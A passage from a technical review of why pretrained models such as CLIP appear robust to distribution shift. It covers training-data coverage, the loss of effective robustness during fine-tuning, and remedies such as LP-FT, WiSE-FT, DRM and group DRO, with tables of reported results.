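Of the two models that score 50 percent on the ImageNet test, the web-trained one is 20.7 points better on the OOD data. Of the two that score 50 percent on the web test, the ImageNet-trained one is better by the same amount. Predicting OOD accuracy from both tests removes this contradiction. Each large model has a logit of 0.847 on one test and zero on the other, so its predicted accuracy is $\operatorname{expit}(0.5 \times 0.847 - 0.2)$, or 55.6 percent, and its $\rho$ is zero.

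On real models, the apparent advantage of web training almost disappeared. The table gives the average $\rho$ of CLIP models trained on each source. Some of these models trained on a full set of 15 million image-text pairs, and others on random samples of 5 to 50 percent of that set.

| OOD test | LAION, one ID test | LAION, two ID tests | YFCC, one ID test | YFCC, two ID tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
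| ImageNet-V2 | +1.4 | 0.0 | +1.7 | −0.2 |
| ImageNet-R | +9.5 | −0.7 | +3.4 | +1.1 |
| Sketches | +8.7 | −1.1 | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| ObjectNet | +4.2 | +1.8 | +3.3 | +1.3 |
| Average | +6.0 | 0.0 | +2.6 | +0.8 |

The fit also improved. In the comparison with LAION, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22 percent of the variation on ImageNet-R, while the two accuracies together explained 98 percent. Zero-shot ImageNet classifiers, which had seemed unusually robust on CIFAR-10.2, lost most of their advantage in the same way, with their average $\rho$ falling from 3.9 to 0.6 points.

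Part of this result could come from the fitting. Accuracy on LAION images separates models trained on LAION from the rest, so a plane fitted to all the models can hide a real difference in robustness between the groups. Shi and colleagues also tested larger CLIP models left out of the fit. For those trained on LAION-400M, the average $\rho$ fell from 22.6 to 1.3 points, although it was still 7.5 points on ImageNet-R. The relation therefore extends to much more accurate models, but this doesn't explain why accuracy on LAION images predicts accuracy on sketches so well. One possible reason is that LAION contains many sketches.

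As with a single in-distribution test, a model with a $\rho$ of zero may still be the best choice for a user. The method requires a test set from each model's training distribution, so it can't be applied directly to OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data are private.

### Removing the most similar images

A more direct test is to remove the training images that resemble the test images and train again. Mayilvahanan and colleagues started from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without duplicates and near duplicates, and added ImageNet's training images. They measured the similarity of two images by the cosine between their vectors in an existing CLIP model. For each test image, they deleted every LAION image that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet training image. The remaining training data was then no closer to any test image than ImageNet is, by this measure.

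| Images removed from the training data | Number removed | ImageNet | Sketches | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Too similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Too similar to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Too similar to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

An ordinary ImageNet model with 68.3 percent ID accuracy would score about 14 percent on sketches. The CLIP model trained without the images most similar to the test set scored 44.8 percent, so it kept about 31 of the 36 points of effective robustness. Near copies of the test images therefore explain only about 5 points of the gain.

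Similarity still affected accuracy. The original CLIP model classified 35 percent of the sketches correctly when LAION had nothing similar, and up to 69 percent when LAION had a duplicate. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also trained a model on only the 100 million LAION-200M images most similar to the six test sets. Its average accuracy was 50.7 percent, the same as with all 200 million, so the less similar half added almost nothing on these tests.

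The deletion rule also limits only how similar the nearest image can be, not how many fairly similar images remain. After the pruning for ImageNet-Sketch, LAION still had 8.9 million images close to the permitted limit of similarity, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet. For example, if the test image was a sketch of a dog, the rule could remove other sketches of dogs but leave millions of sketches of other things.

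### Removing a whole style

A year later, much of the same team removed drawings and paintings as a group. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) labeled 19,000 LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images keep fine texture, as photographs do, while renditions have flat or simplified texture. The researchers trained classifiers on most of these labels, then used the classifiers with strict thresholds to select two datasets from LAION-200M: LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets.

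All the models in the next table are CLIP models trained from scratch on about 57 million images, so the amount of data doesn't explain the differences. The accuracies are averages over the cleaned test sets.

| Training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0 | 39.6 |

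The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on them as the model trained on the random sample. The ratio was similar for training sets from 4 to 57 million images, so more photographs did not make up for the missing renditions. The true effect may be larger, because in a separate labeled sample, about 5 percent of the images that the classifier accepted as natural were not.

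The two studies seem to disagree because they removed different data. The later study ran its classifiers on the earlier study's pruned data and found that at least 11 million of the roughly 16 million clear renditions in LAION-200M remained. The earlier model was therefore still trained on many renditions, though none very close to the test images. A model can apparently learn to classify renditions in general without near copies of the test images, but it learns much less about them from photographs alone.

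The result for renditions does not hold for every shift. On ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A together, models trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION, so exposure to drawings doesn't explain CLIP's gain on ObjectNet's household objects in unusual positions. LAION-Natural may contain many photographs of that kind, but nobody has removed them to test whether they explain the gain.

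Learning from other styles can also help with a style the model has never seen. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that CLIP did significantly better on an unseen style, such as clipart or sketches, after training on several other styles than after training on natural images only. But training on some classes from the test style could leave a model worse at the remaining classes than training on none of that style, so adding sketches of cats might worsen results on sketches of dogs.

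### Images that pretraining did not learn well

Having similar images in the pretraining data may not be enough if the model learned little from them. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) tested this on five image datasets from DomainBed in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*. Before any fine-tuning, they used a CLIP model trained on LAION to compute the cosine similarity between each test image's vector and the vector of its correct label, written as a short text. This alignment score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than similarity to the nearest pretraining image did.

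They then split the test images at a score of 0.21. They discarded images below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and images above 0.4, which often contained the class name as written text. Each method fine-tuned the same CLIP model on several domains and was tested on another. CLIPood and MIRO keep the fine-tuned model close to the pretrained one, and parameter averaging combines the model's parameters from many points in training.

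| Method | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| MIRO with parameter averaging | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| Model also trained on the test domain | 91.0 | 75.8 |

CLIPood's accuracy is 27.6 points lower on the poorly aligned images than on the well-aligned ones. More than half of that drop may come from the images being harder, since even the model trained on the test domain loses 15.2 points. But CLIPood also falls further behind that model, from 6.3 points on well-aligned images to 18.7 on poorly aligned ones. The worst case is Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife-camera photographs. On its poorly aligned images, zero-shot CLIP scored 4.5 percent and the best method 24.9 percent, while a model trained on images from the test cameras scored 83.2 percent.

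Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit what pretraining has already learned and do not learn new features that generalize. The table supports a milder version of this. CLIPood beats ERM by 10.1 points on poorly aligned images, not much less than its 13.6 points on the others. It therefore improves the difficult cases, but leaves them far below what the same kind of model can reach with suitable data. The comparison did not include group DRO or CVaR.

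### New inputs and biased training data

Besides what the pretraining data contain, it matters why a model fails on the shifted data. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, distinguish two causes. A model may fail to extrapolate to inputs unlike any in the task's training data, such as night photographs when it was trained only on daytime ones. Or it may have learned a bias from that data, such as a link between cats and indoor scenes, and fail when the link changes. In the second case, every test image could have come from the training distribution, but some kinds of image are more or less common than they were in training.

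They prove that pretraining helps only with extrapolation in a simple case, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss. Let $W$ be the space spanned by the task's training inputs, and suppose that it leaves out some directions and that the loss has a minimum. Training from initial weights $w_{\mathrm{init}}$ then ends at

$$\hat w = w^*_{\mathrm{task}} + \operatorname{proj}_{W^\perp} w_{\mathrm{init}}.$$

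The first term depends only on the task's data. The second is the part of the initial weights outside $W$, and training never changes it.

Suppose a classifier uses three features: an animal's shape, its background, and signs that the photo was taken at night. If every training photo was taken by day, the third feature is always zero, so training never changes its weight, and a useful weight from pretraining is kept. The weights on shape and background end at the same values from any starting point, so pretraining cannot stop the classifier from relying on the background if doing so lowers the training loss.

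In this setting, DRO with reweighted examples can change the weights on shape and background by giving more importance to cats outdoors, but it cannot change the weight on a feature that is zero in every example. Pretraining has the opposite strengths, so the two methods could correct different errors.

Real networks behaved much as the theorem predicts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet in four ways and fine-tuned two pretrained vision transformers on each version. $\rho$ was close to zero when a color tint was linked to the label only in training or when the class frequencies changed, but it was substantial when the test images had a tint absent from training or were upside down. The baselines came from different stages of training a single model, a narrower basis than the usual collection of models. Familiarity is a less obvious explanation for the gain on upside-down images,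 because such photographs are presumably rare on the web.

They also evaluated 55 pretrained models after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The largest had a billion parameters and had been pretrained on two billion image-text pairs, yet no model had a $\rho$ above 1.8 points on ImageNet-V2. Some had a much higher $\rho$ on sketches. When they divided ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R by whether an image could pass for an ImageNet image, the gain was much larger on the images that could not.

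Pretraining did not correct a bias in the fine-tuning data in a test on hair color. In the CelebA dataset, 24 percent of women are blond but only 2 percent of men, and a CLIP model fine-tuned on all of it had little effective robustness for the worst group. Fine-tuning the same CLIP model on just 64 images, made up of photographs of women and copies edited to show the opposite hair color, gave both high accuracy and high effective robustness. A model trained from scratch on such pairs needed many more examples to reach comparable accuracy. The edited data removed the bias, and pretraining helped the model apply what it learned from women to men.

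The two causes are less separate in practice. Earlier work on language models found that pretraining can help with spurious correlations when the training data include a few counterexamples, because pretrained models generalize better from those examples. Cohen-Wang and colleagues regard this as another form of extrapolation.

### Robustness or coverage?

Pretraining helps most when the shifted data contain kinds of input that the task's own training data lack. For drawings and paintings, the removal experiments show that much of the gain comes from having seen that style before. A smaller part carries over to unseen styles. The gain on ObjectNet has no established explanation.

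Whether to call this robustness depends on what someone wants to predict. The usual definition compares a model with others trained on the task's data, and CLIP's gain on sketches meets it. But "robustness" also suggests that a model will handle the next unfamiliar shift, and a high $\rho$ on sketches is weak evidence of that. "Coverage" is a better name for most of the gain on renditions. It also fits CLIP's weakness on specialized images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite zero-shot accuracies for one CLIP model of only 7 percent on wildlife-camera photographs and 13 percent on satellite images. A hospital choosing a pretrained model would learn more from checking whether the pretraining data included tissue slides like its own than from the model's score on sketches.

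## Does the gain survive fine-tuning, and can a robust objective add to it?

A hospital will usually fine-tune a pretrained model on its own slides before relying on it. Fine-tuning raises ID accuracy, but it can remove much of the effective robustness gained from pretraining. Some methods keep more of that robustness by preserving what the model learned in pretraining. Robust objectives have increased effective robustness further in a few tests, mostly when they brought in new information about which features matter.

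### The rise and fall of ρ

Andreassen and colleagues measured $\rho$ after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Most of their networks were Big Transfer (BiT) models, large ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, on the full ImageNet collection with about 21,000 classes, or on Google's JFT images. They fine-tuned these on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and trained some of the same architectures from random weights for comparison.

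The pretrained models rose well above the baseline trend, peaked partway through fine-tuning, and then fell back toward it. The models that started from random weights never rose significantly above the trend. ID and OOD accuracy both increased while $\rho$ was falling.

OpenAI's largest CLIP model shows how this can happen. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned all of its layers on ImageNet. Its ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.6 to 86.2 percent and its ImageNet-V2 accuracy from 70.5 to 76.8. The baseline that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for this shift is

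$$\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{OOD}) = 0.9225 \operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{ID}) - 0.4896,$$

which predicts 64.7 percent before fine-tuning and 76.9 percent after it. So $\rho$ fell from +5.8 to −0.1 points, although $\tau$ is +6.3.

The loss is smaller on other shifts. One BiT model ended on the baseline for ImageNet-V2 but kept a positive $\rho$ on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. The fine-tuned CLIP model scored 79.8 percent on ImageNet-R and 57.9 percent on sketches, while the ordinary ConvNeXt-B described earlier, with 83.8 percent ID accuracy, scored 51.3 and 38.2 percent. The two models differ by 2.4 points in ID accuracy, which is too little to explain gaps of 28.5 and 19.7 points.

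The peak was higher for larger networks and for those pretrained on larger and more diverse data. Among models pretrained on random fractions of JFT, the peak rose with the amount of data and then leveled off, possibly because these models all trained for the same number of steps. Training on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes after the broad pretraining and before fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 lowered the peak by about a point.

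At its peak, the best BiT model correctly classified 237 of the ImageNet images that every baseline model got wrong, or about a tenth of them. These images came from 198 classes and had no visible pattern. This fits Mania and Sra's explanation, in which a model can leave the line only by getting different images right than other models do. After full fine-tuning, the BiT model's errors resembled those of ordinary models again. But unusual errors alone are not enough for effective robustness, since a CLIP model with a classifier trained on ImageNet still made them and had almost no effective robustness.

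Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to preserve effective robustness during fine-tuning, without success. In one, they mixed ImageNet images into the training data while fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The model's ImageNet accuracy fell from 69 to 63 percent, rather than to 39 percent without the mixing, but $\rho$ on CIFAR-10.1 did not improve. Maintaining accuracy on the original task is therefore not enough to preserve effective robustness.

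### Feature distortion

In *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) argue that fine-tuning changes a network's features much more for inputs like the training data than for other inputs. The last layer adapts to the changed features and may no longer suit the features of other inputs. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* describes this distortion as a failure to update features in directions perpendicular to the in-distribution data.

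A very small network can show the effect. It computes one feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, and multiplies it by a last-layer weight $v$. The correct output is $x_1 + x_2$, and pretraining has already set $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. The new last layer starts at $v = 0$. The only fine-tuning input is $(1, 0)$ and the shifted test input is $(0, 1)$. The correct output for both is 1.

With half the squared error as the loss and very small training steps, the parameters change at the rates

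$$\frac{dv}{dt} = (1 - vb_1)\,b_1, \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = (1 - vb_1)\,v, \qquad \frac{db_2}{dt} = 0.$$

These keep $v^2 - b_1^2$ at its starting value of −1. Training stops when $vb_1 = 1$, at $v \approx 0.79$ and $b_1 \approx 1.27$. The network's output is now correct for the training input but is 0.79 instead of 1 for the shifted input. In the linear classifier of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning leaves the pretrained weights on unseen features unchanged. Here it also leaves $b_2$ unchanged, but the layer after it has adapted to the new value of $b_1$.

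If we train only $v$ first, it reaches 1 and the error falls to zero. Fine-tuning the whole network then changes nothing, and both answers are correct. Kumar and colleagues propose this remedy, called LP-FT, which starts with linear probing (training only the last layer) and continues with full fine-tuning. Real pretrained features rarely suit the new task perfectly, so the second stage still helps ID accuracy. In their tests, LP-FT was 1 percent better on ID data and 10 percent better on OOD data than full fine-tuning alone.

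The benefit again depends on the shift. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) lists results for a smaller CLIP model on ImageNet. LP-FT had an ID accuracy of 81.7 percent, compared with 80.7 for plain fine-tuning. On ImageNet-R, LP-FT scored 72.9 percent and plain fine-tuning 64.0, a gap far larger than one point of ID accuracy could explain. On ImageNet-V2, the scores were 71.6 and 70.4, and the baseline above predicts a gain of that size from the higher ID accuracy alone.

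An untrained last layer can't be the only cause of the problem. Wortsman and colleagues started from the classifier that CLIP builds from class names, which already works well without fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning still lowered average accuracy on five ImageNet shifts from 73.4 to 68.6 percent.

### Averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman and colleagues proposed a simple remedy called WiSE-FT. If $\theta_0$ are the parameters of the zero-shot model and $\theta_1$ are those after fine-tuning, the final model uses

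$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

They recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when nothing is known about the shift. The table shows their results for OpenAI's largest CLIP model, with $\rho$ on ImageNet-V2 calculated from the baseline above.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Last layer fine-tuned | All layers fine-tuned | WiSE-FT, $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
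| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| Sketches | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| $\rho$ on ImageNet-V2 | +5.8 | +0.3 | −0.1 | +1.8 |

The averaged model beats both the zero-shot and the fully fine-tuned model on every test set, so $\tau$ is positive whichever we treat as the parent. However, its $\rho$ on ImageNet-V2 is only about a third of the zero-shot model's.

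Choosing at random between the zero-shot and fully fine-tuned models for each image would give 81.4 percent on ImageNet and 73.7 percent on ImageNet-V2. The averaged model is more than five points better on both, so its gain is not another version of the random-guessing trick.

When only the last layer changes, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model was generally more confident on the shifted images and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet, so the model more likely to be right tends to have more influence on the average. Averaging all the layers of two unrelated networks usually gives a useless model. Averaging all the layers works here because the fine-tuned network started from the zero-shot model's weights, but the full explanation is still open.

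Averaging also makes fine-tuning less sensitive to its settings. After ten passes through ImageNet, models trained with two learning rates differed by only 0.3 points in ID accuracy but by as much as 8 points on shifted data, so a user can't identify the better setting from ID accuracy alone. On six other shifts, WiSE-FT with $\alpha = 0.5$ raised OOD performance over the fine-tuned model by 1.7 to 23.2 points, including 3.5 on FMoW and 6.2 on iWildCam. It lowered ID performance by at most 0.3 points.

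### The same remedies with other models and data

Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, compared these methods on ImageNet, iWildCam and Camelyon17. They used CLIP and MSN, which is a vision transformer pretrained on unlabeled ImageNet images. The table gives $\rho$ and $\tau$ with all the training data. The parent for $\tau$ is always the MSN model without any of these methods.

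| Method | ImageNet shifts, $\rho$ / $\tau$ | iWildCam, $\rho$ / $\tau$ | Camelyon17, $\rho$ / $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSN with LP-FT | +5.2 / −0.6 | −1.4 / −0.2 | −0.5 / +7.5 |
| MSN with WiSE-FT | +6.7 / −0.9 | −3.8 / −5.9 | +6.2 / +12.7 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | +30.3 / +10.8 | +8.5 / −23.2 | −14.6 / −28.5 |
| CLIP with LP-FT | +19.6 / +13.8 | −3.6 / −6.1 | +0.4 / +11.3 |
| CLIP with WiSE-FT | +22.2 / +16.4 | +4.0 / +4.8 | +2.9 / +14.2 |

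Only CLIP with WiSE-FT has two positive values on all three datasets. Its $\tau$ includes the effect of replacing MSN with CLIP, but even when both methods use CLIP, WiSE-FT's OOD accuracy is higher than LP-FT's by 10.9 points on iWildCam and about 3 points on each of the other two datasets.

The Camelyon17 result needs more caution. Its baseline has an $R^2$ of only 0.50, so $\rho$ means little. Singh and colleagues also report using $\alpha = 1$ for CLIP on this dataset. In the formula above, that keeps only the fine-tuned weights, so averaging would contribute nothing to the gain. Zero-shot CLIP is close to chance on tissue slides, so averaging in its weights would help little.

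With very few labeled images, the best method depended on how well pretraining covered the task. For ImageNet subsets with 1 to about 13 images per class, zero-shot CLIP, which uses none of the training images, averaged 57.4 percent on the shifted tests, while a classifier trained on CLIP's features averaged 27.5. On small Camelyon17 subsets, zero-shot CLIP scored 51.6 percent and a trained classifier scored 77.3. A classifier trained on features from DINO, a network pretrained on unlabeled ImageNet pictures, scored 84.3.

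### Question answering

Language models lose effective robustness in much the same way. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022), Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues tested over 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets, including exam questions, news and medical articles. They fitted the baseline to models fine-tuned on all of SQuAD.

Zero-shot models were well above this line, and so were models that used in-context learning, where the input includes a few solved examples and the weights stay fixed. But the model with the highest SQuAD score did about as well on the other datasets as the best in-context model, while scoring over ten points higher on SQuAD. Avoiding fine-tuning would thus give a user more effective robustness but no more OOD accuracy. As with CLIP, the ID dataset, here SQuAD, is not really ID for a model that never trained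 on it.

Among models fine-tuned on a small number of examples, robustness depended on the fine-tuning method. Models given a new last layer to mark where the answer begins and ends in the passage stayed close to the ordinary trend, while those that learned to write out the answer with their existing layers were more robust. Feature distortion would predict this, since only the first group had an untrained layer. For GPT models, increasing the number of training examples from 16 to 1,024 lowered $\rho$.

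Methods that freeze most of the weights, such as adapters and LoRA, did not noticeably improve robustness. Neither did RXF or FreeLB, two fine-tuning methods based on adversarial training. As in the earlier result, models trained with this kind of robust objective stayed on the line, even though they started from a pretrained language model.

### A worst-case term for CLIP

Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Risk Minimization*, report better results with an objective that combines average and worst-case loss. Ideally, they would minimize the average training loss while keeping the loss in every possible domain below some limit. Nobody can compute the worst loss over all possible domains, so their method, DRM, minimizes

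$$R_{\text{average}}(\theta) + \lambda\, R_{\text{core}}(\theta)$$

instead. The second term measures how far the model's predictions are from a fixed set of soft labels, which spread the probability over several classes.

To make these labels, they asked GPT-4 to describe the visible features of each class but not its surroundings. The description of a cougar, for example, mentions its tawny coat and small head but not its habitat. The pretrained CLIP model then scored how well each training image matched the descriptions. The reasoning is that a model relying on backgrounds will fail in some domain, so a model with a low worst-case loss should use only the features that define a class.

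With $\lambda = 0$, DRM is identical to FLYP, which fine-tunes CLIP with its original contrastive loss. Both methods therefore start from the same pretrained weights. ViT-L/14 is a larger CLIP model than ViT-B/16.

| Model and data | FLYP, ID | FLYP, OOD | DRM, ID | DRM, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet and five shifts | 82.6 | 60.2 | 82.0 | 63.2 |
| ViT-B/16, FMoW, worst region | 68.6 | 41.3 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
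| ViT-B/16, iWildCam | 52.2 | 35.6 | 54.1 | 40.0 |
| ViT-L/14, iWildCam | 56.0 | 41.9 | 61.8 | 49.2 |

The clearest evidence comes from FMoW. The two methods have almost the same ID accuracy, so the 4.6-point difference in OOD accuracy is also a gain in effective robustness. The difference is much larger than the 95 percent margins of about one point. Li and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by ID accuracy, so the gain did not depend on using shifted data.

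On iWildCam, much of the gain comes from better ID performance. If we again assume a baseline slope of 1 on the logit scale, it would account for 1.8 of the smaller model's 4.4 points and 5.9 of the larger model's 7.3. On ImageNet, the gains are largest for renditions (+6.4) and ImageNet-A (+5.2), while ObjectNet does not improve.

These gains are harder to credit to worst-case training, because DRM never takes a maximum over distributions and so has no DRO guarantee. Li and colleagues compare the second term to self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own earlier predictions. When they replaced the soft labels with ordinary ones for the larger model on iWildCam, OOD performance was still 45.1. So 3.2 of the 7.3 points came from training with a second set of class texts and combining the two predictions. The other 4.1 depended on the soft labels, which contain knowledge from GPT-4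 and the original CLIP model.

The choice of pretrained model also had a large effect. With FLYP, moving from the smaller to the larger CLIP model raised average accuracy on the ImageNet shifts by 13.2 points, while adding DRM to the smaller model raised it by 3.0. On iWildCam the two gains were closer, at 6.3 and 4.4 points.

### Group DRO on a pretrained vision model

In *Who Needs Labels?*, Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested group DRO on DINOv3, a large vision transformer pretrained on unlabeled images. They adapted the model to several scientific datasets, including the Human Protein Atlas, where the task is to locate proteins in microscope images of cells.

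| Training | iWildCam, new cameras | FMoW, worst group | Protein Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM from random weights | 10.1 | 24.3 | 44.7 |
| DINOv3, fine-tuned with ERM | 43.4 | 40.5 | 52.6 |
| DINOv3, fine-tuned with group DRO | 26.1 | 46.4 | 52.6 |
| DINOv3 frozen, small classifier added | 51.4 | 45.0 | 42.2 |

On FMoW, group DRO has a $\tau$ of +5.9 relative to ERM fine-tuning. This reverses the earlier WILDS result, where group DRO did slightly worse than ERM. All three step sizes that Gardès and colleagues tried beat ERM, with scores from 43.7 to 46.4. But a frozen DINOv3 scored 45.0, so most of the gain may be robustness that ERM fine-tuning had lost. They also used worst-group accuracy on OOD validation data to decide when to stop training, which may have favored group DRO. They do not report ID scores for group DRO, so we cannot calculate $\rho$.

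On iWildCam, group DRO scored 17.3 points lower than ERM fine-tuning, and its score fell to 9.3 with the largest step size. The groups were the 243 training cameras, and Gardès and colleagues attribute the method's instability to cameras with very few photographs. Frozen DINOv3 did far better than either kind of fine-tuning.

The choice of groups also mattered. On FMoW, grouping by year gave 46.4 percent, while grouping by six world regions gave at most 44.6. On the Protein Atlas, 35 groups based on cell type gave 52.6, the same as ERM, while 1,457 groups based on experimental plates gave at most 50.8.

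The paper's own method, FINO, uses this kind of information differently. It continues DINOv3's training without task labels and encourages or discourages features that reveal a chosen fact about each image. On FMoW, it encouraged features that reveal the part of the world and discouraged those that reveal the year. A classifier trained on the resulting features had a worst-group accuracy of 72.1 percent on ID data and 53.3 percent on OOD data. Guiding the same training with the task's labels instead gave 72.3 and 48.3 percent. Using metadata rather than labels therefore raised worst-group OOD accuracy by five points at nearly equal ID accuracy. FINO's OOD score is also 6.9 points higher than group DRO's with years as groups, although part of that difference comes from FINO's extra training on unlabeled satellite images.
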